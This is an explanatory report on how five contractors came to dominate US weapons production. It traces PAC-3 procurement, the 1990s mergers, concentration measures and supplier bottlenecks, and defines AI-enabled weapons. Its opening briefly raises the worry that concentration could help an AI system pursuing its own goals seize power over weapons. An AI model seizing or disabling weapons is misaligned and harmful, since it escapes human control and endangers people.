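# The concentration of US weapons production in a few contractors, and what it means for AI-enabled weapons

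## How American weapons are bought and built

The United States government buys its major weapons from private companies. Five of them build most of the country's combat aircraft, missiles, tanks and nuclear submarines: Lockheed Martin, RTX (formerly Raytheon and United Technologies), Boeing, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman. A growing number of these weapons rely on artificial intelligence (AI) to steer, recognise targets or work together.

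If American weapons increasingly run on AI, having a few companies build most of them raises two worries about who could misuse or disable them. The first is that concentration makes it easier to seize power, whether for people with AI tools or for an AI system pursuing its own goals. The second is that it creates single points of failure, which are elements whose loss stops a whole system and which nobody can replace in time. Judging either worry requires knowing how weapons are bought and built, because the government, the main contractor, its suppliers and the programmers who later update the weapon each control a different part of the process.

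### One missile, from order to update

The Patriot Advanced Capability-3 Missile Segment Enhancement, or PAC-3 MSE, is a convenient missile to follow because its makers and its buyer publish a lot about it. Patriot batteries fire it from the ground at ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and aircraft, which it destroys by flying into them.

The Army orders PAC-3 missiles through its contracting command at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, which received only one offer when it sought bids for production in 2024, according to GovCon Wire's *Lockheed Awarded $5.3B Army PAC-3 Missile Production Contract* (2024). The price was fixed in advance, and the money came partly from the Army and partly from foreign customers. Orders have since grown much larger. In January 2026 Lockheed Martin (2026) announced a seven-year framework to raise annual capacity from about 600 missiles to 2,000, and in July Lockheed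 Martin (2026) said the resulting contract was worth up to $58.62 billion. The U.S. Army describes that award as an "undefinitized contract action", which lets work begin before the two sides have settled the final terms and price, so the final bill could be lower.

Lockheed Martin is the prime contractor for the missile, meaning it contracts directly with the government and is responsible for the whole missile, though not for the whole Patriot system. Raytheon, now part of RTX, is the prime contractor for the radar, as American Machinist's *Pentagon Issues $4.7B More for Missiles* notes.

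Much of the missile comes from sub-tier suppliers, companies that sell parts or materials to a prime contractor or to another supplier. Boeing makes the seeker, the sensor that finds and tracks the target, in Huntsville, Alabama. Business Alabama's *Boeing awarded $2.7 billion multi-year contract for PAC-3 seekers* reports a planned rate of up to 750 seekers a year through 2030. That is too few for a line producing 2,000 missiles a year, and in April 2026 Boeing (2026) announced a separate framework with the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin to triple seeker production. Aerojet Rocketdyne built the solid rocket motor for an earlier version of the missile, as well as the small motors that turn it in flight, according to Army Technology's *Aerojet delivers 2,500th solid rocket motor and 500,000th ACM for PAC-3 missile*. Other firms supply these companies with metals, rare earths and microchips.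 The 2024 contract alone spread work over twelve states.

Lockheed Martin assembles the parts into the complete missile in Camden, Arkansas. The government then has to accept it, which means formally acknowledging that it meets the contract's requirements. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *46.501 General*, officials should ordinarily finish their quality checks before accepting it. The regulation also provides that ownership passes on acceptance, wherever the missile is, unless the contract sets an earlier transfer.

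The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) does much of the checking. *DCMA celebrates teams with more than 250 Years of functional excellence* (Delgadillo, 2026) introduces a quality assurance specialist at the agency's missile office in Tucson who has 45 years of experience. The agency can check a helicopter by flying it, and it reports 21 government acceptance flights for one batch of 25 aircraft. An interceptor can't be delivered after it has been flown into a target, so inspectors have to rely on tests of its parts, sample firings and records. A fault deep in the software could go undetected through all of these.

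The missile also keeps changing after the Army buys it. In March 2023 a PAC-3 MSE hit a ballistic missile target in the first of several tests of new software, which the Army would then install across its fielded batteries, according to the company's account in ASDNews' *PAC-3 Flight Test Paves the Way for New Patriot Software Release* (2023). Lockheed Martin (2025) reported that a further test in June 2025 tried out new seeker algorithms. Some of the missile's performance also depends on software outside it. The Department of Defense's *PAC-3 MSE MSAR* (2023) links its improved flight performance to a software upgrade of the wider Patriot system. Whoever writes and approves the updates can therefore affect how weapons built years ago perform.

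### A market with one main buyer

For weapons like this, the US government is almost the only customer, which economists call a monopsony. Allies buy them too, and seventeen countries, including the United States, rely on PAC-3. But the US government makes many of those purchases on the ally's behalf, through the foreign military sales programme, and contractors cannot lawfully export the weapons without its approval.

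The close tie between weapons companies and a single buyer, the federal government, is older than the present five firms. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025) traces it to the permanent military spending and very complex weapons of the 1950s. The government decides what it wants, pays for most of the technology development and inspects the result.

The Pentagon and its suppliers depend on each other, however. *Why Is the U.S. Defense Industrial Base So Isolated*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that firms with little or no commercial business held 6 percent of the Pentagon's major programmes by value in 1989 and 61 percent in 2024. Such a firm cannot easily turn to car buyers or airlines if the Pentagon cancels an order. But the Pentagon also cannot walk away from the only company that offers to build its interceptor, so it has much less power than a textbook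 monopsonist, a sole buyer with many sellers to choose from. CSIS finds that suppliers have gained substantial leverage wherever only a handful of competitors remain.

The Pentagon has recently become an investor in weapons production as well as a buyer. In January 2026 it agreed to put $1 billion into a new company that will take over the rocket business of L3Harris, a defence firm somewhat smaller than the five largest contractors, according to Semafor's *Pentagon’s $1B stake to shake up defense industry, CEO says* (2026). L3Harris built that business on its 2023 purchase of Aerojet Rocketdyne.

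Some American weapons are made in government-owned, contractor-operated plants, where the government owns the land, the buildings and often the machinery, and a company hires the workforce and runs production under contract. The Army's ammunition plant at Lake City, Missouri, works this way, as does the tank plant in Lima, Ohio, which General Dynamics runs. Lockheed Martin assembles F-35 fighters in Fort Worth on a site the Air Force owns. Owning a plant allows the government to change the operator without moving the plant, as it did in 2020 when Olin Winchester replaced Northrop Grumman at Lake City. Changing the operator of a tank or fighter plant would be much harder, because the company has most of the designs, supplier contracts and experienced engineers.

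### What the five firms build

Lockheed Martin is the largest Pentagon contractor. The F-35 alone accounted for 27 percent of its sales in 2025, according to the company's *Form 10-K*, its annual filing with the US securities regulator. The company also makes the F-16 fighter, the C-130 transport, Black Hawk helicopters, military satellites, the Trident submarine-launched nuclear missile and many smaller missiles.

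RTX supplies many parts for other companies' products. Its Pratt & Whitney division makes jet engines, including the F-35's, and Collins Aerospace makes aircraft parts and cockpit electronics. Its Raytheon division makes radars and missiles, including the Tomahawk cruise missile. Boeing is best known for airliners, but it acquired the F-15 and F/A-18 fighters when it absorbed another company in the 1990s, and in 2025 it won the contract for the Air Force's next fighter, the F-47. General Dynamics builds nuclear submarines, tanks, munitions and Gulfstream business jets, and has a large division that runs computer systems for the Pentagon. Northrop Grumman made the B-2 stealth bomber and, as Army Technology reported at the time, won the contract for its successor, now the B-21, in 2015. It added rocket motors to its business when it bought Orbital ATK for $9.2 billion.

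These firms are rivals, but they also supply and partner with one another. Boeing makes the seeker in Lockheed Martin's interceptor, and Lockheed Martin and RTX produce the Javelin anti-tank missile through a joint venture. Losing one of the five could therefore stop production of another's weapons.

### How the industry shrank

During the Cold War, many arms makers were divisions of companies that mostly sold other things. Ford had an aerospace subsidiary from 1956, and General Motors and General Electric also had defence businesses. The military budget grew by 40 percent between 1980 and 1985, and more industries came to depend on it. The number that sent at least a tenth of their output to defence rose from 21 in 1977 to 45 in 1985, according to a government survey cited by Mullins. This left those industries vulnerable when the Cold War ended and military spending fell.

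In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of the largest contractors to dinner at the Pentagon. One of the guests, Norman Augustine of Martin Marietta, later called the dinner the Last Supper. Perry showed the executives a chart of how many companies the shrinking budget could support. An internal Pentagon study that year had concluded that the country needed two of its five fighter makers and one of its three bomber makers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (1998). Officials declined to pick which companies would survive, and Perry said afterwards that they would "stand by and watch it happen."

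In July 1993 the Pentagon decided to let companies bill it for the costs of mergers. Brookings' *Merger Mania* criticizes this as a secret reinterpretation of the rules. Lockheed Martin alone expected to recover at least $1 billion.

The main deals of the decade moved whole product lines from one owner to another:

| Year | Deal | What changed hands |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Hughes Aircraft buys General Dynamics' missile division | Tomahawk |
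| 1993 | Lockheed buys General Dynamics' fighter business | F-16 |
| 1994 | Northrop buys Grumman | Navy aircraft, including the E-2 radar plane |
| 1995 | Lockheed and Martin Marietta merge | The two firms' aircraft, missile and space businesses |
| 1996 | Lockheed Martin buys Loral's defence business | Includes the former Ford Aerospace |
| 1997 | Boeing and McDonnell Douglas merge | F-15, F/A-18 |
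| 1997 | Raytheon buys Hughes Aircraft's defence business | Tomahawk again |

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What's Left of the Defense Industry* (2005) counts eight major suppliers of military aircraft in 1990 and three in 2005. McDonnell Douglas, for example, merged with Boeing after losing the contest for what became the F-35. The wave of large mergers ended in 1998, when the government moved to block a merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Part of its objection was that a prime contractor that also owned makers of radars and electronic-warfare equipment could choose its own subsidiaries and shut out rival suppliers.

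Mullins attributes the consolidation to falling budgets and rising foreign competition, and notes that other American industries were consolidating under similar pressures. She disputes popular accounts, often citing the count "from 51 to 5", that treat the dinner as the cause. The chronology supports her, since the 1998 magazine account dates the run of buyouts and sell-offs from 1986, seven years before the dinner. She grants that official encouragement may have sped up the consolidation and spared some mergers the antitrust scrutiny they needed. That seems about right. If cost and a single buyer's budget drove the firms to merge, the same pressures will affect any attempt to break them up.

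The latest merger among the largest contractors came on April 3, 2020, when United Technologies combined with Raytheon to form Raytheon Technologies, now RTX. Older lists that count the two companies separately name six firms instead of the current five. The two companies overlapped little. Both mostly built parts for other firms' aircraft, tanks and ships, and they seldom bid against each other, according to *The Incredibly Shrinking Defense Industry* by POGO, a watchdog group critical of the deal.

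Several years before merging with Raytheon, United Technologies sold the helicopter maker Sikorsky to Lockheed Martin for $9 billion. Shortly before the merger closed, it spun off two non-defence businesses, Carrier (air conditioners) and Otis (elevators), Janes reported. The Department of Justice required further sales as a condition of the merger. Its *Justice Department Requires Divestitures in Merger Between UTC and Raytheon* explains that the two companies were the only makers of military airborne radios, so Raytheon had to sell its radio unit. United Technologies had to sell its military GPS and large space-optics units. BAE Systems agreed to buy the GPS unit for $1.925 billion and the radio unit for $275 million if the merger closed, according to AIN's *UTC, Raytheon Tie-up Gets Conditional DOJ Approval* (2020).

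### What makes a weapon AI-enabled

An AI-enabled weapon relies on machine learning or similar software to navigate, find targets, coordinate with other weapons or make decisions. Many weapons contain computers but do not meet this definition.

A remotely piloted drone such as the Predator, from the California firm General Atomics, does not meet the definition of an AI-enabled weapon in its basic form. A crew on the ground flies the aircraft over a radio link, watches its video and decides when to fire. Software keeps it level, but people search for and choose the targets. If the crew came to depend on an image-recognition program to pick out targets, the same aircraft would become an AI-enabled weapon.

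The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) already qualifies as an AI-enabled weapon. Lockheed Martin builds it with sensors from BAE Systems. Naval News' *BAE Systems Receives $117 Million Contract for Next-Gen LRASM Missile Seekers* (2021) describes how the missile flies to an initial point after launch, then uses its own sensors to locate and identify its target and steer into it. BAE Systems' *Long range anti-ship missile sensor production begins* (2017) adds that it can seek out a particular ship within a group. Shephard Media's *BAE begins production on LRASM sensors* uses the word "semi-autonomously", meaning that people choose the target and software has to recognise it, if necessary without GPS or a data link. The missile depends on this software whether it learned from examples or follows rules that engineers wrote, so the difference matters little here.

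A drone that selects its own targets goes further. Its operator sets an area and a type of target, and the drone searches, chooses and attacks without further approval. Pentagon policy uses the term "autonomous weapon system" only for weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such weapons do not require modern AI. Israel's Harpy, which circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it, has worked this way since the 1990s. The PAC-3 MSE is a borderline case because its seeker software tracks and homes in on the target, but Patriot's operators and radar normally determine what it is fired at.

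To misuse or disable the remotely piloted drone, someone would have to get at its crew or radio link. With LRASM, the link matters less after launch, and the recognition software and target data matter more. With a drone that chooses for itself, someone who controlled the code and the mission instructions would come close to controlling the weapon. That code may not belong to any of the five firms, since commercial companies do most AI development, as CSIS points out.

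## How much of the market the largest contractors hold

The five largest contractors receive about a third of the money that the Pentagon commits to contracts, but less than a fifth of its budget. They make well over half of the arms sales of large American companies, and at least one of them is a prime contractor on each of the Pentagon's ten most expensive weapons programmes. The shares differ because each is measured against a different total. A five-firm share, the part of a market that its five largest sellers hold, can therefore be interpreted only if the market is specified.

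### Contracts, budgets and arms sales

*Profits of War* (Hartung and Semler 2025) adds up the five firms' Pentagon contracts for fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The figures are obligations, meaning money the government has legally committed to contracts. In 2025 dollars, Lockheed Martin received $313 billion, RTX $145 billion, General Dynamics $116 billion, Boeing $115 billion and Northrop Grumman $81 billion. Together that is $771 billion out of $2.36 trillion, which the report rounds to $2.4 trillion. The report was published jointly by the Quincy Institute, which argues for a more restrained American foreign policy, and Brown University's Costs of War project. It is the work of critics of the industry, but the contract figures come from the government's own spending database.

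Other rankings count companies' sales to all military customers, at home and abroad. The best-known is the yearly Top 100 of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The newest edition is *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2024*, by Scarazzato, Tian and colleagues. SIPRI plans to release its next data on December 7, 2026. Until then, the most recent figures are in Defense News' *Defense firms soar on ample military spending, testing manufacturing schemes* (2026), which ranks companies by 2025 revenue. Lockheed Martin leads with $72.1 billion, followed by RTX with $46 billion, General Dynamics with $39.4 billion and Northrop Grumman with $37 billion. Boeing had $35.7 billion.

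The percentages below follow from the dollar amounts in each source.

| Total by which the five firms' business is divided | Years | Five firms' share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Pentagon contracts, $2.36 trillion | Fiscal 2020–2024 | 33% | Hartung and Semler |
| All Pentagon spending, $4.39 trillion | Fiscal 2020–2024 | 18% | Hartung and Semler |
| Arms revenue of the world's top 100 companies, $700 billion | 2025 | 33% | Defense News |
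| Arms revenue of the world's top 100 companies, $679 billion | 2024 | 31% | Scarazzato and colleagues |
| Arms revenue of the 39 US companies in that top 100, $334 billion | 2024 | 63% | Scarazzato and colleagues |

The budget share is much lower than the contract share because only 54 percent of Pentagon spending goes to contractors. In the 1990s, the proportion was 41 percent. A group of firms with a steady third of all contracts would therefore have received about 13 percent of the budget then and would receive 18 percent now, without gaining market share from its competitors.

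SIPRI's revenue rankings include only companies that disclose enough data. In 2024 that meant only two Russian and eight Chinese companies, so the five firms' share of global arms sales must be lower than 31 percent. SIPRI also assigns each company to the country of its headquarters, so it counts the output of BAE Systems' American factories as British. The five firms' share of American production is therefore probably lower than 63 percent.

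Arms revenue excludes civilian business, which is a large share of sales for some of the five. Scarazzato and colleagues put the military share of sales at 92 percent for Northrop Grumman and 91 percent for Lockheed Martin, but 54 percent for RTX and 46 percent for Boeing. RTX would rank ahead of Lockheed Martin by total sales, largely because it sells airliner engines and parts.

### How far to trust the contract figures

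Obligations vary widely from year to year. The official list in Seapower's *DoD Releases Report on Defense Spending by State in Fiscal Year 2022* shows $44.5 billion for Lockheed Martin, and the Pentagon's list for the following year shows $61.4 billion, an increase of 38 percent. But SIPRI found no rise in the company's inflation-adjusted arms revenue between 2020 and 2024. The two measures can differ because the government can commit the money for a large batch of aircraft all at once, while the company earns it over several years.

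A single year's share can mislead because the firms' totals jump from year to year. On the fiscal 2022 list, the five firms total $118.4 billion, or about 29 percent of the $414.3 billion in contract spending that CSIS's *Defense Acquisition Trends 2023* gives for that year. That share is approximate because the two figures come from separate tallies. Hartung and Semler's five-year total evens out most of the jumps.

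A larger problem is that agencies do not report classified contracts to the public database, and classified programmes account for about 11 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Hartung and Semler put the intelligence budget for the five years at $514.6 billion, most of it inside the Pentagon's, and cite a 2007 report that contractors received 70 percent of intelligence money. If that proportion still held, about $360 billion in contracts would be missing from the total. The five firms' true share would then be 28 percent if they won none of the secret work and 42 percent if they won all of it. Neither extreme is likely, but the familiar figure of one third is less certain than it seems.

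The database also includes $256.6 billion labeled as foreign military sales to allies. These labels are unreliable, so subtracting the sales would also remove some US purchases. Hartung and Semler found that 69 percent of the largest such obligation of 2024, $2.4 billion to Lockheed Martin for missiles, came from the Pentagon's own accounts. In another case, four of the nine E-2 radar planes bought from Northrop Grumman were for the United States.

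Contract shares also show little about who does the work, as opposed to who deals with the government, because contract records credit the whole value of an order to the prime contractor. Better reporting by the agencies would not remove this distortion. When Lockheed Martin pays Boeing for the seeker in a PAC-3 missile, the money appears under Lockheed Martin alone. A ranking by revenue counts the same seeker twice, because both companies report the money.

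### What the concentration index adds

A five-firm share also ignores how the five divide their portion. Two markets can both have a share of 80 percent, one with five sellers at 16 percent each and the other with a giant at 76 percent and four very small rivals. Economists and competition authorities therefore use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. To calculate it, one takes the percentage share of every firm in the market, squares each share and adds up the results:

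HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + … + sₙ²

A market with one firm scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with a hundred equal firms scores 100. Squaring the shares gives larger firms extra weight, so one firm with 20 percent of a market adds 400 points, while two firms with 10 percent each add 200 between them.

For all Pentagon contracts in fiscal 2020–2024, the five firms' contributions are small:

| Firm | Contracts, $ billion | Share of $2.36 trillion | Share squared |
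|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 313 | 13.3% | 175.9 |
| RTX | 145 | 6.1% | 37.7 |
| General Dynamics | 116 | 4.9% | 24.2 |
| Boeing | 115 | 4.9% | 23.7 |
| Northrop Grumman | 81 | 3.4% | 11.8 |
| Five together | 771 | 33% | 273.3 |

Thousands of other companies hold the remaining 67 percent. Calculating their exact contribution to the index would require each company's share, but none is bigger than Northrop Grumman, which has 3.4 percent. Even if about twenty companies of that size held the whole remainder, they would add only about 230 points. The index for all Pentagon contracts therefore lies between roughly 270 and 500.

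An index of 270 to 500 is very low. The 2023 merger guidelines from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. A market with twenty to thirty-seven equal competitors would have an index between 270 and 500.

If a weapon type has three makers, the index is lowest when each has a third of the market, which gives 3 × 33.3², or about 3,333. Unequal shares raise it. Shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent, for example, give 4,600. With two makers, the minimum is 5,000.

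The index for a single weapon type is thus at least six times the index for Pentagon contracts as a whole, although the companies and the buyer are the same. This is because the total combines products that cannot replace one another. Suppose the Pentagon bought thirty products of equal value, each from a different company that was the only one able to make it. The index would be 10,000 for each product but only 333 for the total, because each company would have 3.3 percent of total spending. An index of 333 would normally indicate a highly competitive market, but the Pentagon would have no choice of supplier for any product.

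The actual total is at least as mixed. The official list for fiscal 2022 ranks Pfizer as the Pentagon's fourth-largest contractor, with $16.7 billion, ahead of Boeing and Northrop Grumman, and the health insurer Humana as seventh. The Office of Local Defense Community Cooperation's *Defense Spending by State, FY 2024* (2025), a later edition of the same series, helps state and local officials judge how much their regions depend on military spending. Counting vaccines and health insurance makes sense for that purpose, but not for judging who could withhold or tamper with a weapon.

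By contrast, at least one of the five firms, or a subsidiary, is a prime contractor for each of the ten largest weapons programmes in the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2025, according to Hartung and Semler's list. The ten are worth $57 billion in all. The F-35 comes first at $12.4 billion, followed by two classes of submarine, a destroyer, the B-21 bomber and the Sentinel nuclear missile. The only other companies listed are the shipbuilder HII, which is a prime contractor alongside General Dynamics on the submarines and the destroyer, and General Electric, which makes the engine for one helicopter.

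### Fewer makers of each weapon

The Pentagon's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) gives the number of American suppliers of ten weapon types in 1990 and 2020. These counts are a few years old and are best treated as history. The right-hand columns show the lowest possible HHI for each number of suppliers, which is 10,000 divided by that number.

| Weapon type | Suppliers, 1990 | Suppliers, 2020 | Lowest HHI, 1990 | Lowest HHI, 2020 |
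|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 769 | 3,333 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 1,250 | 3,333 |
| Satellites | 8 | 4 | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 2 | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Expendable launch rockets | 6 | 2 | 1,667 | 5,000 |
| Tactical wheeled vehicles | 6 | 3 | 1,667 | 3,333 |
| Helicopters | 4 | 3 | 2,500 | 3,333 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 1 | 3,333 | 10,000 |
| Strategic missiles | 3 | 2 | 3,333 | 5,000 |
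| Torpedoes | 3 | 2 | 3,333 | 5,000 |

By 2020 all ten types were above the guidelines' threshold of 1,800, regardless of each contractor's exact share. Four were already above it in 1990. Tanks and torpedoes never had many makers, even at the height of the Cold War budget. The number of makers fell most steeply for missiles, ships and aircraft.

Even these categories are too broad to show how much choice the Pentagon has. "Strategic missiles" had two suppliers in 2020, but a submarine missile cannot replace one built for a silo. Lockheed Martin makes the submarine missile, Trident, and Northrop Grumman is developing Sentinel for the silos. By 2024 the estimated cost of Sentinel had risen from $78 billion to $141 billion, which breached legal limits on cost growth. Such a breach would usually end a programme, but Scarazzato and colleagues recount that the Pentagon carried on because it had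 no alternative to buy. Similarly, the contest for PAC-3 production had only one bidder, although its category officially had three suppliers.

The largest change since 2020 is the arrival of newer companies. SpaceX now launches most American military satellites, according to Hartung and Semler. SIPRI estimates that SpaceX's arms revenue doubled in 2024 to $1.8 billion, but calls the figure highly uncertain. Anduril, a start-up that makes drones and other weapons, was testing a prototype uncrewed combat aircraft in 2026. If the Air Force bought it in quantity, the number of fixed-wing aircraft makers would rise, provided drones and crewed fighters are counted in the same category.

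So far these firms are small compared with the five largest contractors. In Forecast International's *Top 100 DoD Contractors 2024 and Top 10 FY26 Programs*, Anduril enters the ranking at number 74, and the software company Palantir is number 96. Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY ‘25* (2026) reports that federal obligations to national security companies backed by venture capital or private equity grew by 22 percent to $4.3 billion. That is about half of one percent of all federal purchasing that year, which came to $810 billion.

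Hartung and Semler expect SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril to join the top ranks of contractors within several years, once the money from their multi-year awards arrives. That is plausible, but it will take a while to show in the totals, because most of each year's spending continues earlier purchases. Madeline Hart of Palantir estimates in *Keeping Score on Procurement Reform* (2026) that only about $100 billion of the Pentagon's $490 billion in fiscal 2025 went to new purchases. On those figures, cutting the five firms' share by five percentage points in one year would mean moving about $25 billion, a quarter of the new money, to other companies.

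### From 51 companies to 5

The Pentagon's 2022 report is also the usual source for the claim that the American defence industry has shrunk from 51 companies to 5. The report describes both numbers as counts of aerospace and defence prime contractors, but they aren't comparable, because the 51 includes companies of any size that later merged, while the 5 includes only the largest companies that remain.

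Many other prime contractors remain. HII, which builds destroyers and submarines, received $10.5 billion from the Pentagon in fiscal 2023, and L3Harris received $7.5 billion. General Atomics makes the successors to the Predator drone, and Oshkosh makes military trucks. Scarazzato and colleagues list 39 American companies with arms revenue of at least $1.1 billion each. That number isn't comparable with 51 either, because many of the 39 sell parts, consulting or computer services and have never built a complete weapon. A fair comparison would use the same definition and minimum size for both years, which the famous pair of numbers does not do.

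The slogan that 51 companies became five overstates how concentrated the market is. A market of 51 equal companies would have an HHI of 196, and one of five equal companies would have an HHI of 2,000. The index for all Pentagon contracts is far below 2,000. Mullins objects to the "Last Supper" story partly because it uses this count, and is right to be suspicious of it.

The consolidation was real, however. The fall from thirteen missile makers to three does not depend on how the figure of 51 was reached, and it is the better statistic because it covers firms that could have bid for the same work.

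### Whether concentration has risen

Based on figures from Scarazzato and colleagues, the five American firms' share of arms revenue among the world's Top 100 arms companies fell from about 32 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2024. Taken alone, that drop might look like a slight decline in the industry's concentration.

Going further back in the same data would not settle the matter, because the data set on SIPRI's website begins in 2002 and the wave of large American mergers ended in 1998. Most of the consolidation had happened before the data begins, so it can show how the largest contractors changed afterwards but not how they formed.

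The database's coverage has also changed. When SIPRI set it up in 1989, it left out China, the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. It now includes Russian companies from 2002 and some Chinese companies from 2015. Eight Chinese companies had arms revenue of $88.3 billion in 2024, or 13 percent of the Top 100 total. Without them, the five American firms' share that year would be about 36 percent instead of 31, so comparing 2024 with any year before 2015 makes their share look about five points lower than it would on a consistent basis.

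The small decline in 2024 is related to faster growth among the European companies on the list, whose arms revenue rose by 13 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for the American ones. The German firm Rheinmetall grew by 47 percent, mostly by selling armoured vehicles and ammunition as the war in Ukraine continued. The top five also changed in 2024, when BAE Systems replaced Boeing and became the first company from outside the United States to be in the group since 2017.

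The supplier counts and the SIPRI figures can both be correct, because the five firms can lose share of a growing world market while each remains the only American maker of several weapons. Their smaller share does not give the US Army another company to buy an interceptor from.

The firms' share of Pentagon contracts is a better measure of whether concentration has changed for the American buyer, and it has changed only modestly since the 1990s. Hart puts the top five contractors' share during the Second World War at 20 percent and finds that the present five received about a third of contract dollars in every year from fiscal 2012 to 2025. She wants the Pentagon to buy more from companies like Palantir, which competes with the five for contracts, but her figure matches that of Hartung and Semler, who are at least as wary of the newer military technology firms as of the old ones.

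The largest firms' share may have dipped between the end of the merger wave and 2012. A CSIS study reported in Defense Daily's *Post-9/11 Defense Spending Boom Expanded Industrial Base* found that the top five lost market share as spending on the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq grew, because the money drew in more companies. A later CSIS study, reported in Defense Daily's *Top Defense Firms Fared Better Under Sequestration Than Rest Of Industry*, put the largest contractors' share slightly below its 2003 level. It also found that they lost much less than other firms when automatic budget cuts took effect in 2013. Smaller firms seem to gain more than the largest ones from rising budgets and lose more from sudden cuts, but two episodes are weak evidence for a general rule.

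The big five's share of research and development contracts changed much more, falling from 57 percent in 2009 to 29 percent in 2016, according to CSIS figures reported by ExecutiveGov. This may be because large programmes such as the F-35 were moving from development into production, so that money going to the same firms was counted as production spending instead. If so, the fall would not show that the Pentagon had found new developers.

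The newest evidence points to a slight increase in the largest contractors' share. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Spending Surge in Fiscal 2025 Set Contracting Record* (2026) puts unclassified Pentagon obligations at a record $521 billion and describes the largest companies as more dominant than before. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractor Giants Dominate, Tier of Small Firms Shrinks* (2026) finds the same trend across the federal government, where the number of contractors fell by 3 percent in a year and those with less than $50 million in contracts received 6 percent less money. Estimates of the market's size differ, with Bloomberg's total for the Pentagon $31 billion higher than Hart's for the same year.

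The five firms' share of Pentagon contracts has been fairly steady for most of the past two decades. Berenson and van Son (2024), in *Not much has changed among the Top 100 defense market leaders*, treat that steadiness as a failure because the Pentagon has been trying to broaden its supplier base. The big rise in concentration came in the 1990s, within individual weapon types, and has not been reversed.

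Market shares also don't show when a small company faces no competition. Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of Pentagon Vendors Operate Mostly Without Competition* (2026) counted 7,294 companies that received at least 90 percent of their Army, Navy or Air Force money in fiscal 2025 without competing for it. Together they received $97 billion, nearly a quarter of what the three services committed. An award without competition doesn't prove that no other company could do the job, because officials may have been in a hurry. But some of these companies will be the only qualified source of a part, and a company that sells the Pentagon $5 million of a unique component each year adds almost nothing to the HHI, even if a missile cannot fly without it.

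## Production capacity and the suppliers it depends on

A contractor's production capacity is the number of finished weapons that its plants, workers and suppliers can deliver in a given time. Its market share measures the money it receives, which can arrive long before the weapons do. In the third quarter of 2026, the missile business of L3Harris, which makes rocket motors for many American missiles, took orders worth 11.8 times its sales (L3Harris, 2026). Boursorama's *L3Harris dépasse les attentes et relève ses objectifs* (2026) puts those sales at $1.06 billion, so the orders came to about $12.5 billion. Without faster production, the business would need almost three years to fill them.

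For decades arms companies complained that governments spent too little. By 2025, as Defense News noted in its yearly ranking, production bottlenecks had become the main problem in many NATO countries.

### The scarcest part sets the pace

Suppose a company can assemble 600 missiles a year, but its supplier can make only 400 motors. The company will deliver 400 missiles:

output = the smallest of (assembly capacity, motors, seekers, and every other necessary part) = 400

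Doubling the assembly line's capacity to 1,200 missiles would not increase output, because the supply of motors is the limit. Raising motor production to 700 would increase output only to 600 missiles, the most the existing assembly line can build. A stock of 200 spare motors would also allow 600 missiles, but only for one year.

A single capacity figure can be misleading, as the PAC-3 interceptor shows. The Pentagon's budget documents give three production rates for a missile: the minimum that keeps a line going, the rate with one eight-hour shift on weekdays, and the maximum with several shifts and existing tools. Park reports in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* (CSIS, May 2026) that the maximum for PAC-3 is already 2,000 a year. Actual production was about 650. Reaching the maximum would take more workers and more parts, including the extra seekers Boeing has agreed to supply.

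Even with enough capacity, an order takes years to fill. Park gives the example of JASSM, a cruise missile that Lockheed Martin builds for the Air Force. If Congress provides money in October 2026, at the start of fiscal 2027, officials sign a contract about six months later. The first missile arrives 36 months after that, in the spring of 2030, and the last one 11 months later. Multi-year contracts are meant to shorten the six months of negotiation. They shorten the 36 months only if they also lead suppliers to expand or to order early the parts that take a long time to get.

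### Testing for a single point of failure

Whether a supplier without competitors is a single point of failure depends largely on whether the weapon can be built without its item, whether there is a second source (another supplier already qualified to make the same item), and how long a replacement would take. That time has to be compared with how long the military can manage on what it already has. A six-month gap in tank production might go almost unnoticed in peacetime, while the same gap in interceptor production during a war could be very serious.

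Solid rocket motors are the clearest case of production depending on a few suppliers. Almost every American missile needs one, and Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* (2026) calls them a critical bottleneck. The two large established makers are L3Harris and Northrop Grumman, which ABC Money's *Pentagon L3Harris Investment Sparks a Quiet Revolution in How America Buys Weapons* (2026) names as L3Harris's direct competitor.

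A missile can still depend on a single motor supplier even though the industry has two. Motors differ in size, thrust and casing, so a rival would have to design, test and qualify its own version before the military could use it. L3Harris says it has for decades been the motor supplier for GMLRS, a guided artillery rocket that Lockheed Martin assembles. It also makes the rocket's safety and arming device and its proximity sensor.

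Replacing a motor plant would probably take years. In 2023 L3Harris signed a $216 million agreement with the Pentagon to enlarge several sites, including one in Camden, Arkansas. The new GMLRS motor plant there opened in October 2026, and L3Harris (2026) announced at the opening that the plant would begin producing motors "soon". The opening came more than three years after the agreement, even though L3Harris already had the design and an experienced workforce. An emergency might speed up the permits and construction, but a newcomer would also have to qualify its motor. The GMLRS motor therefore looks like a single point of failure on all three counts.

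Camden adds a geographic risk because Lockheed Martin assembles PAC-3 missiles there too. Plant Services' *Lockheed Martin plans $420 million missile manufacturing expansion in Arkansas* (2026) reports seven Pentagon programmes at the company's site. The site covers 2,427 acres, so one explosion would not necessarily stop all production, but a long power failure or a local shortage of skilled workers could delay both motors and finished missiles.

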